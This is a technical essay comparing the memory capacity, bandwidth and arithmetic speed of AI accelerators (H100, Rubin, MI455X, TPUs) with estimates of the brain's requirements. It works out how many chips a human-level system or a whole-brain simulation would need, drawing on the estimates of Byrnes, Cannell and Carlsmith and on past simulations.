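The ratio of memory to arithmetic speed in NVIDIA's accelerators has gone up and down. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but 76% more memory, and Blackwell Ultra has 50% more memory than Blackwell with the same 8-bit speed. The new designs that followed each of these upgrades increased arithmetic speed by a larger factor than memory. Rubin, for example, has 3.5 times Blackwell Ultra's 8-bit speed but the same 288 gigabytes of memory.

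Designers have some choice over the ratio of memory to computing power. Google's next generation includes one chip for training, the TPU 8t, and another for running models, the TPU 8i. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) reports that the 8i has a third more memory than the 8t and a fifth less computing power, so it has about 1.7 times as many bytes per FLOP/s.

### How far are the chips from the brain's ratio?

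At 10^15 FLOP/s and 10^14 bytes, the brain has 0.1 byte of memory per FLOP/s. An H100 has 0.00004, or about 2,500 times less. If the brain's memory is only 100 gigabytes, its ratio is 0.0001 and the gap almost disappears:

| Accelerator | Gap if the brain needs 100 terabytes | Gap if it needs 100 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 2,500 times | 2.5 times |
| Ironwood | 2,200 times | 2.2 times |
| MI455X | 4,700 times | 4.7 times |
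| Rubin | 6,100 times | 6.1 times |

The comparison also depends on the brain's speed, which is uncertain. If the brain performs 10^17 FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's range, and stores 100 terabytes, it has 25 times as much memory per FLOP/s as an H100. At 10^13 FLOP/s, it has 250,000 times as much. If the brain performs 10^17 FLOP/s but needs only 100 gigabytes, the H100 has 40 times as much memory per FLOP/s as the brain.

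Despite the wider gap, a large model fits on fewer Rubins than H100s, because each Rubin stores 3.6 times as much. But the chips' arithmetic would be badly out of proportion to their memory. Just enough Rubins to store 100 terabytes would provide about 6,000 times as much arithmetic as Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain.

The trend also depends on numerical precision. Rubin does 4 × 10^15 dense FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, about four times as many as an H100, and has 3.6 times the memory. The ratio of memory to computing power at 16 bits has therefore barely changed, and the MI455X has slightly more memory per FLOP/s than the H100. Most of the widening comes from faster arithmetic on numbers shorter than 16 bits.

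#### The gap in bandwidth

Bandwidth is closer to what a copy of the brain's circuit would need. Fetching one byte per synaptic event would take 100 terabytes per second, or 0.1 byte per second for each FLOP/s. An H100 provides 0.0017, about 60 times less, and Rubin provides 0.0011, about 90 times less.

Mishra (2026), in *The Dimensionality Gap*, a preprint without peer review, arrives at a much higher requirement:

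bandwidth = neurons × spikes per second × synapses per neuron × bytes per event

If 86 billion neurons each spike once per second, and each spike moves 8 bytes at each of 7,000 synapses, the required memory bandwidth is 4.8 petabytes per second, about 1,400 times what an H100 provides. The 8 bytes cover reading a 32-bit weight and writing a 32-bit result. An average of 0.1 spikes per second reduces the requirement to 480 terabytes per second, and storing each weight in one byte would reduce it further.

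Mishra argues more convincingly that a firing neuron signals thousands of others, whose data may be scattered across memory. He estimates that GPUs reach only about 1% to 10% of their peak bandwidth when accessing scattered data. Storing a neuron's outgoing weights in one block, so that a program can fetch them together, should avoid some of this loss. The program must still update the receiving neurons, but their data take up far less space than the weights because synapses outnumber neurons by at least a thousand to one.

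### Why do chips have so little memory for their arithmetic?

Processors and large memories come from different factories. DRAM, the usual main memory of a computer, stores each bit as charge on a tiny capacitor. Manufacturers optimise DRAM production to pack in as many capacitors as possible, while they optimise logic chips for fast switching. Processors also contain some memory, called SRAM, but it takes far more area per bit. The MI455X has a 192-megabyte SRAM cache, compared with 432 gigabytes of HBM.

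Because the memory is on separate chips, every access takes a lot of energy. In widely used estimates for an older generation of chips, fetching data from off-chip DRAM takes 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, while a 16-bit multiplication takes about 1. HBM reduces the energy per access by placing the memory millimetres from the processor, but an access still takes far more energy than the arithmetic.

HBM is fast because it has a very large number of wires. AMD's MI455X has 12 stacks of HBM, each with a connection 2,048 bits wide, for a total width of 24,576 bits. Each wire carries about 7.6 billion bits per second, which gives a total of 23.3 terabytes per second. ServeTheHome, a site that reviews server hardware, points out that these wires run slightly slower than the previous model's. All of the gain in bandwidth therefore came from tripling the width.

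An ordinary circuit board can't fit that many wires, so the processor and the memory have to sit side by side on an extra layer with much finer wiring, called an interposer (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025, *Scaling the Memory Wall*). Each memory stack also needs space along the processor's edge, and two of the four edges usually go to connections with other chips. Once the other two edges are full, a designer can add capacity only by using denser memory chips or putting more of them in each stack.

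Stacking brings its own problems:

- Every layer below the top one needs vertical channels through the silicon to carry power and signals. They take up space that could hold data. A DDR4 chip from the manufacturer SK Hynix, which is ordinary DRAM, stores 85% more bits per square millimetre than the company's HBM3.
- One bad bond can ruin a stack. If each bond succeeds 99% of the time, 92% of eight-layer stacks work, and the share falls below 90% with twelve layers.
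- A stack has to be about as tall as the processor beside it. The industry's limit was 720 micrometres, and manufacturers relaxed it to 775 to make room for 16 layers. More layers would require thinner chips or a bonding method that leaves no gap between them.
- Heat has to escape through the layers, and DRAM tolerates heat badly. According to Patel and colleagues, HBM failures are the leading cause of GPU failures in large data centres.

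Arithmetic speed has been easier to increase than memory capacity. According to Hashrate Index, a Rubin has 336 billion transistors, 4.2 times the H100's 80 billion. Memory capacity and 16-bit speed grew by about the same factor, but 8-bit speed grew nearly nine times, because designers can fit more multipliers into the same area when the numbers are shorter.

Customers have also had good reasons to buy chips with this balance of computing power and memory. Operators usually process many requests in a batch, so the chip can do a lot of arithmetic each time it reads the weights. Training also uses each weight many times. A chip built to run one brain-scale model for one user would probably have a very different balance.

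### Is the supply of memory growing fast enough?

Between the H100 in 2022 and Rubin in 2026, NVIDIA's figures per chip grew as follows:

- Dense 8-bit speed: 8.8 times, or about 72% a year
- Memory bandwidth: 5.7 times, or about 55% a year
- Memory capacity: 3.6 times, or about 38% a year

NVIDIA now lists the chip's bandwidth as 19.2 terabytes per second, down from the original specification of 22 given in CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72*. Growth has still been much faster than the 25% a year that Mishra uses to predict that one GPU will need another 20 to 30 years to reach 480 terabytes per second. If manufacturers could sustain 55% a year, a GPU would reach that bandwidth about 11 years after the H100.

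Memory capacity has grown less steadily. The H100 came with 80 gigabytes, the same as the larger version of its predecessor, the A100. In 2025, Patel and colleagues expected the Rubin Ultra chip to have 1,024 gigabytes. It would have at least as much memory per FLOP/s as the H100 only if its dense 8-bit speed were no more than about 25 × 10^15 FLOP/s, which is less than one and a half times Rubin's.

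Total memory in use has grown much faster than the memory on each chip. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimates that total memory bandwidth is 68 to 75 million terabytes per second, equivalent to about 20 to 22 million H100s, and is growing by a factor of 4.0 to 4.5 a year. It calculated this by multiplying the number of accelerators of each model that companies shipped by that model's bandwidth.

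Epoch's count covers chips from NVIDIA, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei. The hardest part was separating H100s from H200s, because NVIDIA reports their sales together. Epoch estimated the changeover by fitting a curve to six pieces of public evidence, such as reports of when the H200 entered mass production. The total also includes chips that are in transit, retired or not yet installed.

If bandwidth per chip grows by about 55% a year, the number of chips has to grow by a factor of 2.6 to 2.9 a year to produce Epoch's trend. Most of the increase therefore seems to come from building more accelerators. This doesn't improve the balance inside each one, but many chips sharing the work can still provide enough memory for a very large model.

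#### The shortage of 2026

The memory shortage of 2026 affects ordinary DRAM as well as HBM because both are made from the same kind of silicon wafer. Based on SK Hynix's densities, a gigabyte of HBM3 uses as much silicon as 1.85 gigabytes of DDR4, before counting the stacks that fail. When manufacturers move wafers from ordinary DRAM to HBM, they produce more fast memory but less memory in total.

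Converting a factory also takes special equipment. Patel and colleagues say the main bottleneck is the tools that make the vertical channels, and the bonding machines can be another. SK Hynix bought all its bonding machines for HBM from one company, Hanmi, until it placed a large order with a competitor in late 2024. The following April, Hanmi withdrew its service engineers from SK Hynix's factories, and without them production could have stopped within months. SK Hynix placed a small new order with Hanmi, and the engineers came back.

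Extra supply may not leave much memory spare. Patel and colleagues argue that developers respond to each increase in HBM by building larger models and letting them work with longer texts, until memory is short again.

### Which kinds of memory could close the gap?

HBM is only one of several kinds of memory, and the others offer different combinations of size and speed. A useful comparison is how many times per second a device can read its entire contents, which is its bandwidth divided by its capacity:

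| Memory | Capacity | Bandwidth | Full readings per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-chip SRAM, one Groq 3 chip | 0.5 GB | 80 TB/s | 160,000 |
| HBM, one Rubin | 288 GB | 19.2 TB/s | 67 |
| Ordinary DRAM, one Vera CPU | 1.5 TB | 1.2 TB/s | 0.8 |
| Flash, one very large drive | about 100 TB | about 0.01 TB/s | 0.0001 |

A language model writing for one user typically has to read all its weights from memory for every token. At Carlsmith's firing rates, a copy of the brain's circuit that fetched each synapse's weight only when a spike arrived would read the equivalent of all its weights only 0.1 to 1 times per second. HBM's full contents can be read far more often than that, so the copy would run out of memory capacity long before it ran out of bandwidth.

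#### Lower precision

Using 4-bit numbers instead of 8-bit ones halves both the memory capacity and the memory bandwidth a model needs. Gupta and Mugazambi say Google added 4-bit arithmetic to its TPU 8t because of the bandwidth limit.

A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so the MI455X extends the range by having each block of 16 or 32 numbers share a scale factor. With an 8-bit factor for every 32 weights, each weight takes 4.25 bits.

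Storing each weight in fewer bits saves only a limited amount of memory. At 4 bits each, 10^14 weights still take up 50 terabytes, and Bartol and colleagues' estimate of 4.7 bits per synapse suggests that an exact copy of the brain's connection strengths would need more than 4 bits per weight. Rubin does 35 × 10^15 dense FLOP/s at 4 bits, twice its 8-bit speed, so going from 8 bits to 4 doesn't change the number of weights it can hold per FLOP/s.

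#### Ordinary DRAM

Accelerators usually share a system with general-purpose processors (CPUs), whose ordinary DRAM adds capacity but very little bandwidth. In NVIDIA's GB300 rack, which contains 72 Blackwell Ultra chips, the GPUs have 20 terabytes of HBM with a bandwidth of up to 576 terabytes per second. The CPUs have another 17 terabytes of DRAM with a bandwidth of 14 terabytes per second. The DRAM nearly doubles the rack's memory capacity but raises its bandwidth by only about 2%.

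NVIDIA's Rubin rack has up to 54 terabytes of DRAM beside its 20.7 terabytes of HBM. Counting the DRAM as well as the HBM shrinks the gap with a 100-terabyte brain from 6,100 times to about 1,700. AMD's design for a rack of 72 MI455Xs has less DRAM, with one terabyte for every four GPUs. Each GPU can read this DRAM at about 128 gigabytes per second, roughly 180 times slower than its own HBM.

A Vera CPU can read all of its DRAM 0.8 times per second. That would be far too slow for a conventional language model that had to read every weight for each token, but it is within the range that a spike-driven copy of the brain needs for its size. Ordinary DRAM could therefore suit such a program better than HBM, if the program's memory accesses were not too scattered. Mixture-of-experts models can also use slower memory, because they read only some of their weights for each token.

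#### Flash

Flash, the storage used in solid-state drives, has far more capacity than accelerator memory but is much slower. A single data-centre drive can hold over 100 terabytes, enough for one byte per synapse. At 10 gigabytes per second, reading 100 terabytes takes nearly three hours. Supplying 100 terabytes per second would take about 10,000 such drives.

Flash also wears out, often after a few thousand writes. A learning machine that rewrote every weight once an hour could ruin the drive within months. Flash is better suited to information that the machine rarely changes or rarely needs, such as the spare capacity that Byrnes thinks a learning system may have to keep.

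Ma and Patterson recommend research on high-bandwidth flash, which stacks flash chips in much the same way as HBM. It could offer about ten times HBM's capacity at a similar bandwidth, which language models need, but flash's limit on writing would remain. Ten times Rubin's memory would be 2.9 terabytes per chip, and the gap with a 100-terabyte brain would fall to a factor of about 600.

#### Large on-chip memory

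Using SRAM on the processor increases bandwidth but reduces capacity. The Groq 3, an accelerator that NVIDIA sells in racks to work alongside Rubin, has about 500 megabytes of SRAM with a bandwidth of about 80 terabytes per second. It has about four times Rubin's bandwidth but less than a five-hundredth of its memory. Storing 100 gigabytes would take about 200 of these chips, and storing 100 terabytes would take about 200,000.

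Other designers use smaller amounts of SRAM to avoid reading from HBM repeatedly. The TPU 8i has 384 megabytes, three times as much as Google's previous generation, so that it can keep more of the KV cache on the chip. AMD's chip can send the result of one memory read to several processing units at once. These methods help when a program reuses the same data, but do little when it needs a different weight each time.

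#### Computing inside memory

A computer can save bandwidth by doing arithmetic where the data are stored. Some designs place small processors in or beside the memory chips, so that only the results have to travel. Others use the memory cells to multiply. A cell's electrical conductance represents a weight, the voltage across it represents an input, and the current through it is their product. Joining the outputs of many cells adds their currents, as Sarpeshkar described for neurons.

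Computing inside memory eases the bandwidth limit but doesn't increase capacity. Any circuits added to a memory chip take up area that could store data. Analogue cells also introduce noise and errors, and the circuits that convert between their currents and digital numbers can use up much of the energy saved. Stacked memory may offer a compromise because each HBM stack already has a layer of logic at the bottom. Patel and colleagues expect custom versions of that layer to become an important feature of HBM4, and designers could use it for arithmetic without giving up space in the memory layers above.

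#### Brain-inspired chips

Neuromorphic chips copy some features of the brain's organisation. Intel's Loihi 2 keeps each group of artificial neurons next to the memory for its connections, and does most of its work only when spikes arrive. This eases the limit on memory bandwidth, much as computing inside memory does, but tightens the limit on capacity because the connections have to fit in on-chip memory.

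Mishra says one Loihi 2 chip supports roughly a million neurons and a billion connections. Intel's own figure is about 120 million connections. Storing 10^14 synapses would take 100,000 chips by Mishra's figure and more than 800,000 by Intel's.

The usual argument for these chips is that they use less energy. Mishra estimates about 10 picojoules per operation for Loihi 2 and 60 for an H100. But the H100's specifications, 700 watts and 989 trillion dense 16-bit FLOP/s, imply only about 1.4 picojoules for a multiplication and an addition together. The GPU is that efficient only when its arithmetic units are busy. If it runs at 1% of its peak speed and still draws full power, the energy rises to about 140 picojoules, and a chip that works only when spikes arrive could have a large advantage.

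SpiNNaker, a machine at the University of Manchester with about a million small processor cores, stores its connection data in ordinary DRAM. Each chip has 18 cores and 128 megabytes of it. When a spike arrives, a core fetches the connection data for the neuron that fired. Using DRAM makes it easier to add capacity than on Loihi, but the weights again have to travel between chips. The whole machine has about 7 terabytes of DRAM, roughly a fourteenth of what 10^14 one-byte synapses would need.

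Mishra proposes relieving both limits by stacking at least ten layers of neuromorphic circuits and connecting them with light. The first device would have a billion neurons and 10^13 connections, about a tenth as many connections as the brain has synapses. Nobody has built one, and Mishra acknowledges that cooling so many layers is an unsolved problem.

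## How many accelerators would one human-level system need?

A system that runs on several accelerators needs enough of them to do its arithmetic, hold its data and read that data in time. The number of chips is therefore the largest of three quotients:

- Arithmetic: FLOP/s the system needs ÷ FLOP/s one chip achieves
- Capacity: bytes the system has to hold ÷ bytes one chip holds
- Bandwidth: bytes per second the system has to read ÷ bytes per second one chip can read

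A chip's achieved speed is its peak speed multiplied by its utilisation. An H100 has a peak of 2.0 × 10^15 dense FLOP/s on 8-bit numbers, so at 30% utilisation it achieves 0.6 × 10^15 FLOP/s. The 30% is an assumption, and many programs achieve much less.

Suppose a system needs 10^15 FLOP/s, Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, and has 10^14 weights of one byte each. The arithmetic requires 1.7 H100s, or two in practice. The weights take up 100 terabytes, which fills 1,250 H100s at 80 gigabytes per chip. The system therefore needs 1,250 chips, which together run at about 0.04% of their peak speed. With 16-bit numbers, the H100 computes half as fast and the weights take up twice the space, so the arithmetic requires four chips and the weights require 2,500.

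### When does memory become the limit?

Memory capacity and arithmetic need the same number of chips when

M ÷ C = F ÷ (u × P), or M = F × C ÷ (u × P)

Before rounding up to whole chips, memory and arithmetic require the same number of chips when M = C × F ÷ (u × P), where M is the memory the system needs, C is the memory on one chip, F is the FLOP/s the system needs, u is the utilisation and P is the chip's peak FLOP/s. For a system that needs 10^15 FLOP/s on H100s, M is 80 gigabytes × 10^15 ÷ (0.6 × 10^15), or about 130 gigabytes. Above this, memory is the tighter limit. But the arithmetic already requires two H100s, which together hold 160 gigabytes, so the count rises only if the system needs more memory than that.

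The crossover rises in proportion to the FLOP/s a system needs, from 13 gigabytes at 10^14 FLOP/s to 13 terabytes at 10^17. Poor utilisation also raises it. At 1% utilisation instead of 30%, a system that needs 10^15 FLOP/s takes 50 H100s, and memory becomes the limit only above 4 terabytes.

The table shows the larger of the arithmetic and capacity quotients, rounded up to whole chips. It assumes 8-bit arithmetic at 30% utilisation.

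| FLOP/s needed | Chip | 100 gigabytes | 10 terabytes | 100 terabytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | H100 | 2 | 125 | 1,250 |
| 10^14 | Rubin | 1 | 35 | 348 |
| 10^15 | H100 | 2 | 125 | 1,250 |
| 10^15 | Rubin | 1 | 35 | 348 |
| 10^17 | H100 | 167 | 167 | 1,250 |
| 10^17 | Rubin | 20 | 35 | 348 |

If the system needs 100 terabytes of memory, it takes 1,250 H100s to hold it, whichever estimate of computing speed in Carlsmith's range is right. At 30% utilisation, those chips provide 7.5 × 10^17 FLOP/s, which is more than the top of that range. The dispute over how many FLOPs a synaptic event is worth therefore doesn't affect the chip count for a brain-scale model, but it does for a 100-gigabyte system, which needs two H100s at 10^15 FLOP/s and 167 at 10^17.

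Memory is more often the limit on newer chips. For example, a system that needs 10^17 FLOP/s and 10 terabytes of memory is limited by arithmetic on H100s but by memory on Rubins. Even so, 348 Rubins is a modest installation that would fill about five of NVIDIA's 72-chip racks.

These counts are minimums because they leave no room for working memory and include only the strength of each connection. If the program also stores a 36-bit address for each connection, the memory needed rises from 100 terabytes to 550, and the number of H100s rises from 1,250 to about 6,900.

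### How often does the program read its weights?

The bandwidth quotient depends on whether the program reads every weight at each step or only the weights of synapses that receive a spike. For 10^14 one-byte weights, the numbers of chips are roughly:

| What the program reads | Bytes per second | H100s | Rubins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only synapses that receive a spike, at 0.1 spikes per second | 10^13 | 3 | 1 |
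| Only synapses that receive a spike, at 1 spike per second | 10^14 | 30 | 6 |
| Every weight, 10 times per second | 10^15 | 300 | 53 |
| Every weight, 100 times per second | 10^16 | 3,000 | 520 |
| Every weight, 1,000 times per second | 10^17 | 30,000 | 5,200 |

Holding these weights takes 1,250 H100s or 348 Rubins, so memory capacity remains the limit for a spike-driven program. For a program that reads every weight at each step, memory bandwidth becomes the limit at about 42 steps per second on H100s and 67 on Rubins, because each chip can read its whole memory only that many times per second.

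A brain-scale language model writing ten tokens per second would stay below both thresholds, but a network updating every connection each millisecond would far exceed them and need about 30,000 H100s.

The spike-driven counts assume that the chips read memory at their peak bandwidth. If Mishra is right that GPUs reach only 1% to 10% of that peak on scattered data, the 30 H100s in the table become 300 to 3,000. Near the top of that range, the system would need more chips for bandwidth than for memory capacity, though storing each neuron's outgoing weights together would make the reads less scattered.

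A compact system has less to read, so two H100s can read all 100 gigabytes of it 67 times per second. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes does the same calculation for his original limit of 10 gigabytes. An RTX 4090, a gaming GPU with a bandwidth of about one terabyte per second, can read that much 100 times per second. Byrnes thinks this is very likely enough for thinking at human speed, but admits that he has no tight argument for it.

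Byrnes also doubts that a person consults everything they know for each thought. In his example, Alice shows Bob a painting and asks whether it reminds him of anything. Nothing comes to mind until she mentions a silly drawing of him that she made in eighth grade, and then he sees the resemblance at once. If Bob's brain compared the painting with every memory several times per second, he would not have needed the hint. Byrnes concludes that most of what a person knows is probably dormant at any moment.

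People do need reminding, so the conclusion is plausible for the brain. A program benefits only if it can identify which weights to skip without reading them first. Mixture-of-experts models do this with a small network that selects the weights for each token, but nobody has shown that a human-level system could leave most of its memory unread.

### Running sparse circuits on dense hardware

Jacob Cannell accepts 10^14 synaptic events per second as a reasonable estimate for the brain, but he argues that a GPU would need closer to 10^17 FLOP/s than 10^14 to run the brain's circuit. He reasons that a GPU reaches its advertised speed only when it multiplies dense matrices (complete grids of numbers), and the brain's connections don't fill a grid.

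His calculation has two steps:

- A grid of all the possible local connections, at least nine-tenths of them zeros, has about 10^15 entries.
- A dense multiplication processes every entry at every step, whether or not a spike has arrived. At 100 steps per second, that makes 10^17 operations.

The result is 1,000 times the number of synaptic events. A factor of ten comes from the empty entries, and a factor of 100 comes from updating each synapse 100 times per second when it receives only one spike per second. Cannell counts a multiplication and an addition as one operation. The usual convention counts them as two, which makes the total 2 × 10^17 FLOP/s. He expects the cerebellum to require even more computing power because its connections are sparser.

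At 30% utilisation, 167 H100s can supply 10^17 FLOP/s, but a single system using the dense method would need many more to store and read the grid. At one byte per entry, the grid alone fills the memory of 12,500 H100s. Reading it 100 times per second takes 10^17 bytes per second, which is the memory bandwidth of 30,000 H100s.

Cannell makes a similar point and estimates from memory bandwidth instead of peak FLOP/s. He calls peak FLOP/s useless for one system thinking one thought at a time, because the system uses each weight only once each time it reads that weight from memory. At one byte per operation, 10^14 operations per second require the memory bandwidth of 100 RTX 4090s.

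That count covers only bandwidth. An RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory, so 100 of them hold 2.4 terabytes, and 10^14 one-byte weights would need about 4,200. His estimate also assumes that the program reads only the synapses that receive spikes, a different program from the one that needs 10^17 FLOP/s. A designer can save memory by storing only the synapses that exist, or use the chip's matrix units efficiently by storing the whole grid, but not both.

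Byrnes argues that a program need not copy the circuit connection by connection. In some theories, the brain represents an idea by activating a small random subset of a huge pool of neurons. A programmer could give each idea a serial number instead. The cortex also groups roughly 100 neurons into a closely connected unit called a minicolumn, and he thinks a program might do a minicolumn's work directly, without simulating its neurons. If so, the program would not need to reproduce the brain's sparse wiring. But nobody yet knows what a minicolumn computes, so there is no such program whose computing needs could be measured.

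### One gaming GPU or a thousand GPUs?

Byrnes and Cannell give answers that differ by a factor of about 1,000. Byrnes's belongs at the top left of the table of chip counts. He gives these probabilities in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*:

- 75% that one high-end gaming PC of January 2023, with an RTX 4090, is enough for a human-level system at human speed
- 85% that one high-end gaming PC of 2033 is enough for a human-level system at 20% of human speed or better

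He defines a human-level system as one that can invent new science and technology as well as the mathematician John von Neumann could. He also allows three years of work on efficiency after the method becomes widely known, so his estimate doesn't apply to the first such system.

By the three-quotient rule, one RTX 4090 may not be enough. Byrnes gives its speed as 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, so at 30% utilisation it would take four cards to reach his limit of 10^14. This shortfall matters little, because he considers that limit very conservative and the card is faster on low-precision numbers. Memory is a bigger problem. His original limit of 10 gigabytes fits easily into the card's 24, but the 100 gigabytes he adopted in June 2024 would take five cards. He kept his probabilities unchanged when he raised the limit, which is consistent only if he expects the true figure to be well below 100 gigabytes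 or the PC to keep some of the data in slower memory.

Cannell's estimate belongs in the right-hand column. He thinks intelligence requires a network about the size of the brain, and that holding one takes around 1,000 GPUs. Byrnes reports this as an estimate for training, but the weights take up as much memory when the system runs. So many GPUs are needed because of memory, since Cannell considers one GPU roughly equal to the brain in nominal FLOP/s. At 80 to 100 gigabytes each, 1,000 GPUs hold 80 to 100 terabytes. He adds that they could run about 1,000 instances of the same mind at once.

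A commenter on Byrnes's essay who works on accelerators independently reached almost the same number. He assumed 68 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 1,000 updates per connection per second, which takes 6.8 × 10^16 operations per second. He calculated that 17 H100s could do this at their advertised speed with sparsity. At 30% of the dense speed, it would take about 115. But the connections take up 68 terabytes at one byte each, so he raised his estimate to 960 GPUs, costing perhaps $50 million in total. Using the lower speed doesn't change that estimate, because 68 terabytes would still fill 850 H100s.

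Byrnes and Cannell disagree about how far the brain's memory can be compressed, and this affects the number of accelerators more than their disagreement about speed. Cannell assumes the machine needs a stored number for every synapse, which takes 100 terabytes, while Byrnes assumes it needs only enough memory for what a person has learned, which takes 100 gigabytes. A system with Byrnes's memory and Cannell's speed of 10^17 FLOP/s would need 20 Rubins, while one with Cannell's memory and Byrnes's speed of 10^14 FLOP/s would need 348.

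Other published answers cover only speed. According to Byrnes, the median forecast from 108 people on the forecasting site Metaculus was that an AI equal to humans would need 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s five years after one is first demonstrated. The arithmetic alone would take 500 H100s. Byrnes thinks the forecast is at least 3,000 times too high. He suggests that the forecasters may have assumed little progress in algorithms, or that a very large and wasteful language model could meet the question's lower standard for human parity.

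At the other extreme, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has said that a superintelligence could probably get human-level thinking out of a 286, an Intel processor from 1982. He wouldn't be surprised if human programmers could eventually do it on a home computer from 1995, though he thought they might need a hundred or a thousand years to get close. Byrnes objects that a 286 can address only 16 megabytes of memory, which he doubts could hold enough knowledge to do what people do. Memory capacity is also the reason Cannell's number is so large.

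#### Where Byrnes thinks he could be wrong

Byrnes lists ways his estimate could be too low by a factor of 1,000 or more. Of these, he thinks the most likely is that researchers will miss some principle the brain uses to save computation, make up for it with scale, and still not have found it years later. He next lists unknown problems in general, and then the possibility that his argument about memory is confused and he should have counted synapses. In that case, he says, a human-level system might need 10 to 100 terabytes of memory.

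If that is the case, his answer would move to the right-hand columns of the table, between 125 and 1,250 H100s. He lowered his probabilities slightly after hearing Cannell's criticism. His 75% probability therefore depends partly on how much memory thinking takes, and neither man has direct evidence about that.

### How much hardware have brain simulations used?

In practice, the largest brain simulations have used far more hardware than one byte and a few FLOPs per synapse would require.

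| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Hardware | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich, 2005 | 10^11 | almost 10^15 | 27 processors | too little to store the synapses |
| K computer, 2013 | 1.7 × 10^9 | 1.0 × 10^13 | 82,944 processors | about 1 petabyte |
| Digital Brain, 2024 | 8.6 × 10^10 | 4.8 × 10^13 | 14,012 GPUs | does not store individual synapses |
| NEST GPU on Leonardo, 2025 | 2.3 × 10^8 | 2.6 × 10^12 | 1,024 GPUs | 66 terabytes |
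| CerebroSim on LineShine, 2026 | 8.6 × 10^10 | 10^14 | 18,432 nodes | 10.6 petabytes |

Eugene Izhikevich's simulation is the clearest case of a program limited by memory, because it could not store its connections and had to regenerate them. According to his description, quoted in *Simulation of Large-Scale Brain Models*, one second of simulated activity took 50 days on 27 processors running at 3 gigahertz, so the program ran about 4.3 million times slower than a brain. The student news site TCU 360 put the data at more than 10,000 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 125,000 H100s.

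His run also gives a rough check on speed. Simulating one second took 27 processors at 3 gigahertz 50 days, or about 3.5 × 10^17 clock cycles. That is only a few times the top of Carlsmith's range, although a cycle is not a FLOP and many of the cycles went into regenerating connections.

#### Storing every synapse

A 2013 simulation on the K computer, a Japanese supercomputer, stored its synapses in memory instead. According to DV Hardware, it took 40 minutes to simulate one second of brain activity, 2,400 times slower than a brain. Futurism reports that each synapse took 24 bytes. At that size, the 10.4 trillion synapses took up about 250 terabytes, a quarter of the memory the simulation used.

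Each synapse takes more than one byte partly because the program also stores its target and delay, and partly because a simulator has to allow for learning, as Medical Xpress explains. Markus Diesmann, one of the project's leaders, described the model as 1% of the brain's network. He predicted that computers capable of about 10^18 operations per second could simulate the whole network, and he hoped they would arrive within a decade.

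Diesmann also contributed to a more recent simulator that runs on GPUs. In *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) ran a random network on up to 1,024 A100s of the Italian supercomputer Leonardo. Each GPU had 64 gigabytes of memory and held 2.5 billion synapses, or one for every 25 bytes. They found that in very large models the peak memory on each GPU depends mainly on its number of synapses, while the neurons take up little.

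Golosio and colleagues projected that JUPITER, a newer supercomputer in Germany, could run 2 × 10^10 neurons and 10^14 synapses, about as many as the human cortex has. To test networks larger than Leonardo's operators allowed them to run, they had four GPUs build only their share of a much larger network. This measures the memory and time needed to set up the network, but no spikes travel through it. Futurism's *Computer Brain* described the work as a demonstration that the network could run on JUPITER, which makes it sound closer to a completed simulation than it was.

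#### A simulation the size of the brain

In September 2026, a Chinese team reported simulating 86 billion neurons and 10^14 synapses on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026, *CerebroSim*). Each LineShine node has two processors, with a total of 64 gigabytes of HBM and 512 gigabytes of ordinary DRAM. The whole-brain model needs at least 4,608 nodes to fit in memory. Together they have 2.65 petabytes, or about 27 bytes per synapse.

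That is close to the K computer's 24 bytes and Leonardo's 25, though the three figures don't measure quite the same thing. Scientific American's *IBM Simulates 4.5 percent of the Human Brain* (2011) reports that IBM's Blue Gene used 147,456 processors with a gigabyte each for 10 trillion synapses, which is somewhat lower, at about 15 bytes per synapse. At 25 bytes per synapse, 10^14 synapses would need 2.5 petabytes, and the number of H100s would rise from 1,250 to about 31,000.

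The simulation sustained 24.4 × 10^15 FLOP/s on LineShine nodes with a combined peak of 2.2 × 10^18, a utilisation of about 1.1%. That figure is for 64-bit arithmetic on general-purpose processors, so it doesn't apply directly to an H100, but it suggests that 30% utilisation is optimistic for a spike-driven program. At 1.1% utilisation, reaching 10^15 FLOP/s would take about 45 H100s instead of two, still far fewer than the weights require.

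The same simulation used at least 2.4 × 10^16 FLOPs for each simulated second, unless it ran faster than a real brain, which would have been extraordinary. That figure is a plausible estimate of the brain's speed, above Carlsmith's central estimate but below his upper limit of 10^17.

#### Regenerating synapses instead of storing them

Feng and colleagues also describe a modern version of Izhikevich's method. Their model draws each neuron's connections at random. A computer's "random" numbers come from a formula that always gives the same sequence from the same starting number, so when a neuron fires, the program can run the formula again and get the same connections, weights and delays. In a test on 144 nodes, this method and a more compact index together reduced memory use to 21.8% of the original, with a negligible effect on running time.

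Simulations can use far fewer GPUs if they don't store every connection individually. Golosio and colleagues needed 32 older V100 GPUs to store a model of the macaque monkey's visual cortex with 24 billion synapses, and it ran about 15 times slower than real time. According to NVIDIA, another team ran a model of the same size on a single workstation GPU by generating the connections whenever spikes arrived. Golosio and colleagues report that the Digital Brain project also fitted its 48 trillion synapses into 14,012 GPUs without storing each one individually.

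Regeneration works only while the synapses stay fixed. In CerebroSim they never change, because Feng and colleagues judged the biological evidence too weak to model learning across the whole brain. Learning would change the weights in ways the formula doesn't reproduce, so the program would have to store every change.

#### Why adding chips doesn't always help

The three-quotient rule assumes that a system can divide its work perfectly among its chips, but simulations fall far short of this. A spike may have to reach neurons on thousands of other processors, and each message is tiny. In the LineShine run, the average message was 357 bytes, while a network link usually needs packets of 4,000 to 8,000 bytes to approach full speed. If sent separately, the messages would use only about 4% of the network's bandwidth.

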